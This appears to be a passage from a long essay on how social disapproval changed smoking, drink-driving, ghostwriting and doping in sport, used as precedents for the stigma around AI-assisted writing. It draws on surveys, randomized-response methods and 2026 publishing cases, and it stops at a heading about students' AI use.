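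To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the public thinks an offense deserves a penalty of 2. Each officer will enforce a harsher penalty only if it exceeds 2 by no more than a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the law sets a penalty of 4, 80% of officers enforce it, and offenders who meet an officer receive 3.2 on average. If it sets a penalty of 10, only 20% enforce it and the average is 2. But if years of mild enforcement persuade the public that 5 is fair, half of officers will enforce a penalty of 10, and the average rises to 5.

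California's smoking laws roughly followed this path. The state began with a modest tax and later banned smoking in most enclosed workplaces and in bars, and some towns eventually banned it on beaches or in apartment buildings. Kahan's theory is hard to test, though, because whether a law is a nudge or a shove depends on public feeling, which researchers rarely measure beforehand. Britain's 1967 act seems to be a counterexample, since it cut deaths quickly even though the public tolerated drink-driving. Kahan could reply that the police showed the reluctance he describes by testing few drivers afterwards.

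### How a law signals disapproval

A law can also change behavior by showing people what others think. In *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that legislators generally try to please voters, so a new law is evidence of what voters want. Even if it is never enforced, the law can correct people who underestimated how much others disapproved of something. California's tobacco tax was an unusually clear signal because voters approved it themselves, so any smoker who followed the result learned that most people who voted were willing to make cigarettes more expensive.

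According to *From social accessory to societal disapproval* (2022), ashtrays in public places once signaled that smoking was acceptable, and smoke-free signs now signal that it is not. *Changing the Story on Health and Racial Equity* uses the term "policy feedback" for the way tobacco laws, once in force, shifted public beliefs. Because law and disapproval can strengthen each other, their effects are hard to separate.

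Nadler (2017) argues that people's responses to a law depend on their commitments to particular social groups. One group may see a ban as common decency while another sees it as contempt from outsiders. The signal a law sends can also backfire if officials justify the law by saying that everyone is breaking it, because people may conclude that breaking it is normal.

### The costs of making smokers ashamed

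Shame can push smokers to quit, but it can also lead them to avoid doctors, which can be dangerous. *Impact of advice to quit smoking on rating of care* found that up to a third of patients dreaded questions about smoking from their family doctors and reported delaying or avoiding care. Current smokers expected the most stigma and were the most likely to avoid care, much as some athletes who use banned drugs avoid doctors. But asking about smoking did not lower patients' ratings of their care, and patients whose doctors had motivated them to quit felt respected, so how doctors ask probably matters.

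Stigma also affects lung cancer patients, including those who never smoked. *Tobacco Use, Stigma, and Coping in Lung Cancer* reviews studies of patients and reports that about 60% of the never-smokers in the largest sample experienced clinically significant stigma. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* describes a study in which nearly 20% of lung cancer patients said others had told them they deserved the disease for smoking.

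Daily smokers are now more likely than other people to be poor. As better-off people quit, smoking becomes a sign of poverty, and contempt for smokers falls on people whose standing is already low. Research cited by Schoenaker and colleagues found that richer smokers are more likely to hide the habit from family, friends and colleagues. But poorer smokers do not always feel more stigma, since people around them may smoke too. Schoenaker and colleagues found no sign that embarrassment or disapproval made poorer smokers less likely to try to quit, although their one-week study was too short to detect slow demoralization.

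### May public health use stigma?

In *Stigma and the Ethics of Public Health* (2008), the ethicist Ronald Bayer argued that smoking was a possible exception to the view that stigma always does harm. The AIDS epidemic had convinced many health officials of that view, because stigma drives people away from testing and treatment. Bayer thought that if making smokers ashamed prevents many early deaths, including among the poor, officials should weigh its burdens against the lives saved instead of ruling it out. Whether it was justified would depend largely on how severe the stigma was and whether smokers could escape it by quitting.

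The legal scholar Scott Burris objected that Bayer had confused teaching people that smoking is harmful and unwelcome indoors, which a state may do, with stigma in Goffman's sense, which marks a person as inferior. Burris thought it was cruel and wrong for a government to use stigma. Kirsten Bell and colleagues, in *Smoking, stigma and tobacco denormalization* (2010), added that the policy can deepen inequality and make it harder for smokers to get care.

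Condemning an act without degrading the person is harder in practice than in theory. In the Australian study, the feeling that best predicted attempts to quit was embarrassment about telling people "I'm a smoker", which concerns the person as well as the act. That favors Bayer's view that shame can be useful. It does not show that officials need to create shame, since the California program blamed the industry and emphasized harm to bystanders. Some smokers accept the trade-off. One interviewed for *As for stigma?* said smoke-free areas added to stigma but called this "a necessary evil".

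### Conditions for success

Smoking and drink-driving share four conditions. Because both cases are successes, they cannot prove that every condition is necessary, but the list is useful for comparing other practices with them.

- Other people can detect the act. Smoke has a smell, and a breath test reveals alcohol. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* notes that if many people must learn about a violation before punishment can work, there may be no punishment at all.
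- The act harms identifiable people other than the person who does it. Bar workers breathed other people's smoke, and drunk drivers killed passengers and pedestrians. Graff and Ackerman point out that campaigners against childhood obesity have no equivalent of secondhand smoke.
- People have an acceptable alternative. Drinkers can take a taxi or let a sober friend drive. Smokers can step outside, use nicotine patches or switch to e-cigarettes, which about 7% of American adults now use.
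- The law pushes in the same direction, as some governments are now trying to make it do for deepfakes. Taxes, indoor bans and breath tests worked alongside disapproval, and the brief success of the 1967 act suggests that a law may need disapproval as much as disapproval needs the law.

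## What has disapproval done to ghostwriting?

Ghostwriting, or publishing a text without crediting its writer, has always been easier to hide than smoking or drink-driving because readers usually can't tell who wrote a text. Some circles treat it as routine and others as a disgrace, which makes it a useful precedent for AI writing.

### Why some ghostwriting is acceptable

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports that people use ghostwriters because they lack time or skill, because a famous name sells books, or because they want to look more credible. Few people think less of a president for having speechwriters. Listeners want to know what the president will commit to, and a president who delivers a speech is bound by it whoever wrote it. People buy a celebrity's memoir to read about the celebrity's life, and many assume that a professional helped write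 it. But someone who buys a literary novel is paying for the author's own imagination and prose, which a hidden writer replaces. Scholars who put their names on a paper are claiming to have done the work.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' written criteria require an author to have contributed substantially to the conception or analysis of the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for it. A president who only reads out a speechwriter's text meets just the last two criteria. Audiences don't consider this fraud, because they don't expect more from a politician.

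Expectations can differ even within fiction. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a Guardian article in which Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist, says she knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. Hart says Amazon's algorithm favors authors who publish at least monthly. Readers of such books may care more about the next story than about who wrote it.

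But convention excuses ghostwriting only toward readers who know about it. Someone who believes that a senator wrote every word of a memoir is still mistaken about what they bought. Likewise, if most people come to assume that executives use AI for their speeches, an undisclosed AI speech will deceive few of them, but an undisclosed AI poem may still deceive nearly everyone who reads it.

### Hidden writers in medical journals

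Ghostwriting in medicine can endanger patients. Typically, a drug company pays a firm to draft an article that favors its product and then recruits an academic to sign it, so doctors mistake marketing for independent judgment. In 2009, a court released documents showing that the drug company Wyeth had used ghostwritten articles to promote its hormone treatments for menopause. A researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Gift authorship common in psychology, survey suggests* (2024) says that in some fields, leaving certain authors out is "simply better for the credibility of the findings".

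In *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011) surveyed the corresponding authors of 896 articles that six leading medical journals, including the Lancet and JAMA, published in 2008. About 70% replied. Of the articles they reported on, 7.9% had a ghost author, meaning an unnamed person who had contributed substantially, such as a paid writer or statistician. Ghost authors were more common in research articles (11.9%) than in editorials (5.3%). In a similar survey of articles from 1996, the overall figure was 11.5%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

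Honorary authorship, in which someone is credited without doing enough to earn it, barely changed. It affected 19.3% of articles in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, a difference that chance could explain.

Between the two surveys, many leading journals began asking whoever submitted a paper to confirm that nobody else had contributed, according to Science News' *Ghost authors remain a chronic problem*. Some also required authors to list what each of them had done. Both rules rely on authors to be honest, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) reports that the journals requiring these lists had no less ghost or honorary authorship than the others.

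The decline in ghost authorship might partly reflect concealment, since Wislar and colleagues acknowledged that authors may not admit to a stigmatized practice. If ghost authorship had not declined but 31% of the authors who would once have admitted it now denied it, the reported rate would still have fallen from 11.5% to 7.9%.

However, the ghostwriters' own reports also suggest a real decline. In a survey of professional medical writers in America and Europe, the share of their contributions that went unacknowledged fell from 62% in 2005 to 42% in 2008. Ghostwriters have less reason to deny the practice than the academics who sign their work. As a reader commented on The Scholarly Kitchen's article, the 42% is a share of professional writers' work, not of all medical articles.

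These figures show that more of the writers got a credit, but not that drug companies hired fewer of them. The journal Neurology went further and required papers to list as an author any medical writer who had written the first draft or answered the reviewers' comments. People seem to have disapproved mainly of hiding the writer, so an author could avoid disapproval by disclosing the help instead of giving it up.

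Honorary authorship is still common. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* combines 19 surveys and finds a much lower rate when researchers are asked about it directly. When surveys explained the editors' criteria and asked researchers whether a co-author was honorary, 18% said yes. When surveys asked what each co-author had done and the analysts applied the criteria, the figure was 51%. Shame may not explain the whole gap, because some researchers may not know the criteria or may reject them.

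Ghost authorship is rarer outside medicine. In a survey of social scientists, *And the credit goes to …*, 3.4% of 1,878 papers had at least one ghost author, and about 43% had an honorary author. The respondents believed ghost authorship was more common than it was.

### When the ghostwriter is an AI

Draxler and colleagues tested whether people would treat AI as a ghostwriter. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, they asked 30 people to create four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, edited an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI texts and accepted an AI text unchanged for the fourth. When asked whom each text should belong to, they generally said the AI-generated ones belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the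 author field of each AI postcard, and most gave their own name. Draxler and colleagues called this the AI Ghostwriter Effect. Training the AI on a participant's own writing made no measurable difference.

In December 2022, the researchers gave 96 other people two ready-made postcards each, saying that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other. In fact, an AI had written both. This time, participants chose authors from a list, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. The share crediting the AI rose from about a fifth in the first experiment to about three-quarters, most likely because the list offered the AI as an option, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. This suggests that many people in the first experiment left out the AI because they had not thought to name it, not because they were ashamed.

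Medical journals' forms did not have a similar effect, probably because authors who hid a ghostwriter had something to lose. Nobody received the postcards in the study by Draxler and colleagues, who expected people to disclose AI less often when more was at stake. Even so, one participant feared that recipients would be offended by a sender who couldn't be bothered to write.

In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) say that writers are far less likely to credit AI than human collaborators. The second postcard experiment supports this only modestly, since the gap was eight people out of 96. Fang and Lee also list factors that may affect disclosure, including the writer's effort, whether readers could detect the AI, and how often other writers disclose. They suggest that writers may disclose only the AI use that readers would notice anyway, but they had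 not yet tested how the factors combine.

More recent evidence suggests that people who are proud of their work may still not be open about using AI for it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people in August 2026 to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. Respondents' willingness to disclose AI use often depended less on pride or a sense of ownership than on what they expected colleagues or clients to think. One respondent said AI had helped them think more clearly, but they would be careful about saying so: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Some would tell colleagues but not clients.

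Social pressure can also keep people quiet about AI's failures. A lecturer in the survey would not tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because those colleagues loved the technology and would not tolerate any complaint about it. Only 52 people completed the survey, and most were heavy AI users whom the researchers reached through their own networks, so it cannot show how common either kind of silence is.

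### Punishment in publishing

Publishers have reacted much more harshly to suspected AI use than participants in these studies had reason to fear. In September 2026, critics accused the Quebec author Thélyson Orélien of using AI to write his prize-winning first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, removed the novel from its list of finalists. It cited analyses by researchers and journalists that pointed to AI use, and allegations of plagiarism in Orélien's earlier work (Glorieux, 2026, *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations*). Orélien later acknowledged the plagiarism.

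The Quebec author's publisher, Boréal, at first helped him gather evidence that he had written the book himself, but he abandoned the effort. *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins amid AI allegations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that sales had slowed by then, though Boréal would not give figures. Days later, Boréal said metadata in some of the files showed that AI had been used during the writing. It announced that it would not reprint the novel or publish him again (Glorieux-Stryckman, *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use*, 2026). The German publisher Rowohlt canceled its edition.

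Orélien still says that he wrote the book. Boréal could not establish exactly how he had used AI, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), a report on the news pages of a company that sells AI writing software. It is therefore unclear whether AI corrected his sentences or wrote whole chapters. Because of the admitted plagiarism, it is also impossible to tell how severely the book trade would have punished AI use alone.

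A British publisher's scan with the AI detector Pangram suggested that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, might be AI-generated. Her agent withdrew the book in November 2026, and foreign deals reportedly began to unravel, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). Mertens denies using AI and says she has 11 drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. As of late November, nobody had publicly established whether the suspicion was correct.

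Publishers have a legal motive as well as disapproval for avoiding AI-written books. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher that buys an AI-written novel may be unable to stop others from copying it. The essay describes how the first-time novelist Jerry Falade's two-book deal, reportedly worth $2.4 million, collapsed in July 2026. His agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI, although nobody had found that a machine wrote the book. Falade says the story, characters and voice are his.

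If hiding AI use carries a 5% chance of losing $2.4 million, the expected loss is $120,000, which is probably more than the time saved is worth to most first-time novelists. As in the office example, frequent false accusations would weaken this deterrent.

### Human-authored labels

Some writers now try to show that their work is human-written, before anyone accuses them of using AI. In January 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on their books. Authors can still use AI in minor ways, such as checking spelling, and the Guild relies largely on their word.

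Such a label tells readers more when more honest authors use it. Suppose that humans wrote 60 of 100 new novels and AI wrote the other 40, and that 10 of the 40 carry the label falsely. If half of the human authors use the label, 75% of labeled books and 50% of unlabeled ones are human work, so a missing label means little. If 90% of them use it, the figures are 84% and 17%, and readers will start to suspect any book without it. Widespread use would therefore put pressure on honest authors who had not registered, as well as on those hiding their use of AI.

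### Where authorship matters less

Hart's career shows that the same disapproval can achieve little when a writer reaches readers without a publisher. She has received abuse and death threats. She told the news agency AFP that she had published more than 370 AI-assisted books in 20 months and had sold over a million books, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She is launching AI software for authors, so she has a commercial reason to advertise her success.

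Hart is open about her method but not about which books she makes with it. She writes under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), and her proofreader looks for signs of AI. She advises other authors not to disclose their AI use, although Amazon's self-publishing service requires them to report AI-generated text to the company. Critics can attack Hart, but they cannot easily steer readers away from her books without knowing which ones are hers.

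Disapproval probably deters AI use most among novelists who depend on publishers, because publishers are selling the author's own voice and one discovery can end a career. But the canceled contracts cannot show how many of these novelists have given up AI and how many now follow Hart's advice.

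## What has disapproval done to doping in sport?

A laboratory can find a banned drug in an athlete's blood or urine, whereas nobody can prove from a novel's text alone that its author used AI. The public calls dopers cheats, and sport backs this up with investigators and long bans, so few stigmas have had as much official support. Even so, researchers who surveyed athletes at one event in 2011 have published estimates of both 11% and 57% for the share who had doped in the past year.

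### How doping became a disgrace

Chemists isolated testosterone, the main male sex hormone, in 1935, and Soviet weightlifters were using steroids by the 1950s. Sports officials mostly ignored doping until the British cyclist Tom Simpson died in the 1967 Tour de France after taking amphetamines. The International Olympic Committee drew up its first list of banned substances that year and began testing at the 1968 Games. In the 1970s it added anabolic steroids, which are testosterone and its synthetic relatives, to the list.

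Two scandals hardened opinion against doping. The Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson won the Olympic 100 meters in 1988 and lost the medal days later, after testing positive for a steroid. In 1998, French customs officers found a carload of drugs belonging to Festina, a leading team in the Tour de France. Governments and sports bodies founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) the following year.

In the 1980s, doctors began giving kidney patients synthetic erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, and endurance athletes soon misused it. In 2009, WADA introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks each athlete's blood values over time to detect signs of manipulation, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026).

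An athlete who tests positive for a drug with little use except doping typically gets a four-year ban (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*). American athletes in the sports with the highest risk of doping must name an hour of every day when testers can find them. Few employers could demand anything similar to check for AI use.

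In 2021, the US Anti-Doping Agency tested 3,229 athletes and sanctioned 32, or about 1%. Davoren and colleagues point out that such a figure cannot show whether anti-doping works, because no athlete would test positive if the system deterred everyone or if it detected nobody.

*Anabolic-Androgenic Steroid Misuse* reports that steroid use has declined among elite athletes since the bans and become more common among amateurs. It cites estimates that about 6% of men, and about a quarter of men who go to gyms, have used steroids at some point. The decline is hard to verify because nobody measured elite use reliably before the bans. The spread to gyms is not clearly displacement either, since most steroid users there never competed at a high level. They took up the drugs in a setting where nobody tests them and friends may admire the results.

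### Asking a question without learning the answer

Surveys could fill the gap left by the tests, but athletes have good reasons to lie. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of elite German athletes in which 0.2% admitted doping when asked directly. Among other athletes, chosen at random and questioned in a way that concealed each person's answer, the estimate was 6.8%. Both methods gave a figure of 7% for illegal drug use, so these athletes apparently found doping harder to admit than using illegal drugs.

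The method that concealed the answers was a form of randomized response, which uses chance to hide each person's answer while still letting researchers estimate the total. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), by the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, used another version with 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. WADA commissioned the work.

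Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew, without saying who it was. If the birthday fell between the 1st and 10th of a month, a tablet told the athlete to answer a harmless question: whether that person was born between January and June. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only the yes or no, so they could not tell which question an athlete had answered.

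Out of 1,000 athletes, about 667 should get the doping question and 333 the birthday question. About half of the 333, or 167, should say yes because of a birthday. If 450 athletes say yes in all, the other 283 must be among the 667 who answered about doping, and 283 is 42.5% of 667. As a formula:

true share = (share answering yes − (1 − *p*) × *q*) / *p*

Here *p* is the chance of getting the sensitive question and *q* is the known share of people who would answer yes to the harmless one. If *p* = 2/3, *q* = 1/2 and 45% of people answer yes, the true share for the sensitive question is (0.45 − 1/3 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 42.5%.

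A yes doesn't prove that an athlete has doped, but it makes it more likely. In this example, about 79% of those who say yes have doped, compared with 42.5% of all athletes. An athlete who senses this may prefer to say no, regardless of the instructions.

The survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha had doped in the past year, with margins of error of four to five percentage points. At the same competitions, 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests were positive, according to the University of Tübingen's *Many doping cases remain undiscovered in professional sport* (2017). The comparison is uneven, because the survey asked about a whole year and the tests were done at the competitions. After allowing for possible wrong answers, the researchers still concluded that at least 30% in Daegu and 45% in Doha had doped.

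The public had to wait six years for the full results. WADA embargoed them, the New York Times published part of them in 2013, and a British parliamentary committee released a draft in 2015. The paper appeared in 2017, after a lawyer negotiated an agreement with WADA and the athletics federation. Until then, athletes had mainly the test results to go by, which suggested that nearly everyone was clean. Publishing a much higher figure for doping may have been honest, but it could also have weakened the norm among athletes who stay clean only because they think others do.

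### Two estimates for the same athletes

In Daegu, the same athletes also answered a second kind of question, as did a separate group in Doha. They read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so athletes who had not doped should have reported 2 on average, and any excess should have come from dopers. But the average in Daegu was about 1.8, which implied a doping rate below zero, so many athletes had evidently reported too few true statements.

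Petróczi, who had also worked on the original survey, analyzed these answers with new colleagues in the 2022 paper. Athletes whose total was 0 or 5 shared a single response button. If everyone had answered correctly, 6.25% of athletes would have pressed it, regardless of how many had doped. In Daegu, 12.8% did. The best-fitting analysis assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and pressed one of the buttons for low totals. On that assumption, an estimated 31.9% of athletes in Daegu did this and 21.2% had doped. For Doha, the estimates were 9.9% and 10.6%.

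Petróczi and colleagues also gave reasons why the original survey's figures might be too high. Some countries don't record every birth, and people there may use January 1 as their official birthday. Anyone who thought of such a person would have answered the harmless question and said yes. Athletes who wanted to avoid the doping question could also have thought of someone whose birthday led them to the harmless one. If everyone had done this, half would have said yes and the formula would have given 50%, even if nobody had doped.

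These errors would have had to be very large to explain the whole gap. If the true share in Daegu was 21.2%, about 22% of athletes would have had to think of someone with a January 1 birthday for that error on its own to raise the estimate to 43.6%. Dodging alone would have required nearly four in five of the athletes who should have answered the doping question to avoid it. A mixture of the two is easier to believe, but some dopers probably also answered no, which would have lowered the estimate.

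Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that the new figures came from the second question format and so were not a reanalysis of the original answers, as another paper had implied. They argued that athletes who had to keep a running total in their heads could easily have miscounted. Allowing for this, they estimated from the same answers that at least 36.7% of athletes in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha had doped. They also simulated 1,000 athletes, of whom 55% had doped and who reported only three-quarters of their true statements. Applied to these simulated athletes, the 2022 method put the share who had doped at 11.2%.

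| Method | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Randomized response | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting statements, 2022 analysis | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting statements, allowing for miscounts | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

The two ways of analyzing the counts fitted the athletes' answers about equally well overall, so the answers alone cannot show which is right. A question about dietary supplements is a better check, because other research finds that roughly 70% of elite athletes take them. Randomized response gave 70.1% in Doha, while the 2022 analysis gave 8.6%. Petróczi and colleagues agreed that 8.6% seemed low and attributed it partly to the wording of the question. The low figure makes their doping estimates hard to trust, though athletes had less reason to dodge a question about supplements than one about doping.

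Other evidence supports a lower figure. Data from athletes' biological passports suggested that 18% of endurance athletes in Daegu had manipulated their blood, but this figure excludes steroids and athletes in other events. Petróczi and colleagues list 19 studies of elite sport that used indirect questions, with estimates from 0% to 58%, most of them below 25%. Ulrich and colleagues reply that most of these studies covered less competitive events. However, a study that used two methods on the same British club athletes estimated doping at 55.4% with randomized response and 12.8% with counting, so the method can affect an estimate more than the choice of athletes does.

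Davoren and colleagues avoided these puzzles by asking athletes directly. In 2020, they sent an anonymous online survey to American athletes subject to the WADA rules, and just over half of those eligible, 1,398 people, gave usable answers. Between 6.5% and 9.2% reported using something banned in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. Many had used cannabis during a competition period, and only 2.9% reported drugs or methods from the categories that athletes use mainly to dope. Reported use was no more common in high-risk sports than in low-risk ones, which they suggest may be a sign that more frequent testing works in high-risk sports. But the German study shows that direct questions can miss a lot of doping, so the low figure may partly reflect shame.

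The lower of the two Daegu estimates is that 21.2% of athletes had doped. If that is right, and 0.5% of tests were positive, testing at the championships caught roughly one doper in 42. At that rate, even today's four-year ban would amount to an expected loss of about five weeks. The real deterrent is stronger, because athletes are tested all year and also risk losing medals, income and their reputation.

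### Condemning doping while using drugs

Athletes who secretly dope can sound like the firmest supporters of the norm against doping. Petróczi, Aidman and colleagues (2010), in *Virtue or Pretense?*, asked 82 athletes about drug use and then tested their hair. Twelve admitted having used performance-enhancing drugs. The laboratory confirmed steroids or EPO in the hair of ten athletes, all of whom had denied ever using such drugs. The twelve may have used drugs too long ago for the hair tests to detect.

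The researchers compared the attitudes of 14 of these athletes, including six who had denied drug use despite a positive test. Those six disapproved of doping about as strongly as clean athletes did, said they felt no pressure to use drugs, and on average gave the lowest estimates of how many others doped. Averages from six people are unreliable, but a survey that asked only about attitudes would have counted all six as evidence that the norm was working. A survey of opinions about AI could mislead in the same way.

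### What hiding costs a drug user's health

Steroids can damage the heart, cause infertility and lead to depression, and a doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes them may miss the cause. Some users don't tell their doctors because they fear judgment. A man interviewed for *Exploring Anabolic Androgenic Steroid Use Among Cisgender Gay, Bisexual, and Queer Men* needed a cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal heart rhythm, and mentioned his steroid use only moments before it began.

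*A review of recent evidence on androgen abuse from interviews with users* (Grant, Minhas and Jayasena, 2023) found that steroid users often distrusted doctors, feared stigma and turned to one another for advice, which can spread bad information. *Support for people who use Anabolic Androgenic Steroids* (Harvey, Keen and colleagues, 2019) describes men who collected clean needles for friends who feared being recognized at the needle service. In *Athletes and Medical Staff in Elite Contact Sports*, most of the elite athletes surveyed had never discussed cannabis with medical staff and a majority would hide using it, although athletes and staff both broadly supported its medical use.

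Steroid users also avoid health services for reasons other than stigma. Henriksen, Havnes and colleagues (2023), in *Health service engagement, side effects and concerns among men*, surveyed 90 Norwegian men who had used steroids for at least a year. All had had side effects, and 49 had never sought treatment for them. About 80% of those 49 said the side effects weren't serious enough, and about a quarter thought health workers knew too little about steroids. Of the 41 who had sought help, 38 were open about their steroid use. The men had volunteered for a study of steroids, so they may have been less secretive than other users. Doctors interviewed for the studies that Grant and colleagues reviewed also admitted they knew too little, so some of the users' distrust is reasonable.

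The clearest figures on stigma come from a study of people who mostly did not use steroids. Luderer, Stockreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors*, questioned 119 inpatients at a German addiction unit, about three-quarters of them dependent on alcohol. Because they feared worse treatment, 49.6% had long hidden their substance use from medical staff, 36.1% had avoided care when sick, and 29.4% had broken off a treatment. The 36.1% may overstate how many stayed away, because the question asked whether patients were reluctant to seek help. It may also understate avoidance, because the sample left out people too ashamed to enter a hospital at all.

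Patients who shared society's low opinion of them were the most likely to hide their substance use. A patient at the 75th percentile for this internalized stigma had 5.6 times the odds of hiding it compared with one at the 25th percentile. *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy* reports that guilt led many women to hide their drug use but led some others to seek prenatal care.

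The use-or-hide model therefore leaves out one burden of secret doping. Besides the effort of hiding and the risk of exposure, a user loses the help of people who could spot a mistake. An employee who hides AI use has a milder version of the same problem, since they can't ask a colleague to check the tool's answers without revealing where they came from.

### The Enhanced Games

In May 2026, athletes competed in Las Vegas at the Enhanced Games, whose organizers allowed and encouraged drugs that other competitions ban. Athletes there had little reason to hide doping, and the money every competitor earned gave them an incentive to take part (Folsom, 2026, *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format*). When the organizers presented their plans in 2025, they had advertised $250,000 for each winner.

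The American swimmer Cody Miller, an Olympic medalist, trained in Abu Dhabi while using performance-enhancing drugs, and a television crew filmed him and several other athletes (Pelshaw, 2026, *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs*). Athletes could also enter the Enhanced Games without taking drugs, as the American Olympic relay champion Hunter Armstrong did.

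Athletes at the Enhanced Games beat only one world record, according to *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026), and sports federations do not recognize records set at such an event. The drugs may help elite athletes less than people imagine. The strongest competitors may also have stayed away, so the drugs were making up for a weaker field.

Many people in swimming reacted to the Enhanced Games with contempt. The Australian Olympic champion Ariarne Titmus said the event made her blood boil and joked that the swimmers might as well wear fins, according to Frodyma (2026), in *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games*. Blacker (2026), in *Behind All The Narcissism And Histrionics*, called the Games hollow. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, had gone further in 2025 and adopted a rule that can exclude anyone who takes part in or supports an event that embraces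 doping, even if they race clean.

Competitors and their supporters talked mainly about money. The American swimmer Ryan Lochte, who won 12 Olympic medals, called the payouts "life-changing" and praised what they did for athletes (Frodyma, 2026, *Ryan Lochte on Enhanced Games*). Few swimmers earn much from their sport, so one large payout can exceed several seasons' ordinary income.

An invented example shows why it is hard to separate the effects of money, bans and stigma. Suppose one swimmer expects to earn $40,000 a year for two more years, and another expects $100,000 a year for five. Each could win $250,000 at the Enhanced Games but would then lose all future income from the sport. The first would gain $170,000 by entering, so disapproval would keep them out only if they valued avoiding it at more than that. The second would lose $250,000 and would stay away even if nobody disapproved.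 The entrants would therefore mostly be athletes near the end of their careers, whether the stigma was weak or fairly strong.

Armstrong's decision helps somewhat, because he accepted the criticism and the risk of exclusion without benefiting from the drugs. Money, or the attention that came with it, was probably enough to attract him. His refusal to take the drugs suggests that he regarded doping as a separate question. He may have refused because of the health risks, his own values or the hope of returning to ordinary competition.

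*Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026) reports Armstrong's claim that eight members of the national team, including Olympic gold medalists and world champions, asked after the event how to enter the next Games. Unlike a swimmer about to retire, these athletes still had places in ordinary competition to lose. The federation's rule had not changed, but they had just seen that the organizers paid, which suggests that doubts about the money had held some of them back. However, Armstrong had competed in the Games himself and had some reason to make them look popular, and asking how to enter risks far less than entering.

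## Do students and researchers stop using AI or stop admitting it?

Universities have no equivalent of a doping test for AI writing, so they depend on people's honesty more than sports federations do. They already depended on it to prevent plagiarism.

### Copying and buying essays before chatbots

Donald McCabe, a management professor at Rutgers University, spent more than two decades surveying students about cheating. In North American surveys he published in 2005, 38% of undergraduates admitted copying or paraphrasing a few sentences from a printed source without citing it, and 36% admitted doing so with an internet source. Far fewer admitted serious offenses. About 7% said they had copied a source almost word for word, and 3% said they had handed in a paper from an essay mill, a business that sells essays to students.

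In a 2018 review, Philip Newton combined 71 samples covering more than 54,000 students. On average, 3.5% said they had paid someone to do their work, but in samples from 2014 onward the figure was 15.7%. The samples came from different countries and used different questions, so part of the rise may reflect which students the researchers reached.

McCabe is best known for his work on honor codes, under which students pledge not to cheat, often sit exams without supervision and help judge classmates who break the pledge. He surveyed over 12,000 students on 48 campuses in 1990, 1995 and 1999. On campuses with honor codes, serious cheating was typically a third to a half lower on tests and a quarter to a third lower on written work. In a 1993 paper, McCabe and Linda Treviño reported on about 6,000 students at 31 colleges. Students' beliefs about how much their classmates cheated were more strongly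 linked to their own cheating than any other influence measured, including the severity of the penalties and the chance that someone would report them.

These figures may overstate how much honor codes reduce cheating. Many colleges with codes were small, private and selective, so their students may have been less likely to cheat even without a code. Students who have signed a pledge may also find it harder to admit breaking it, so part of the gap may be concealment, as with ghost authorship. Cheaters may also tell themselves that everyone cheats, in which case their own cheating partly shapes their beliefs about classmates.

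### How many students use AI, and for what

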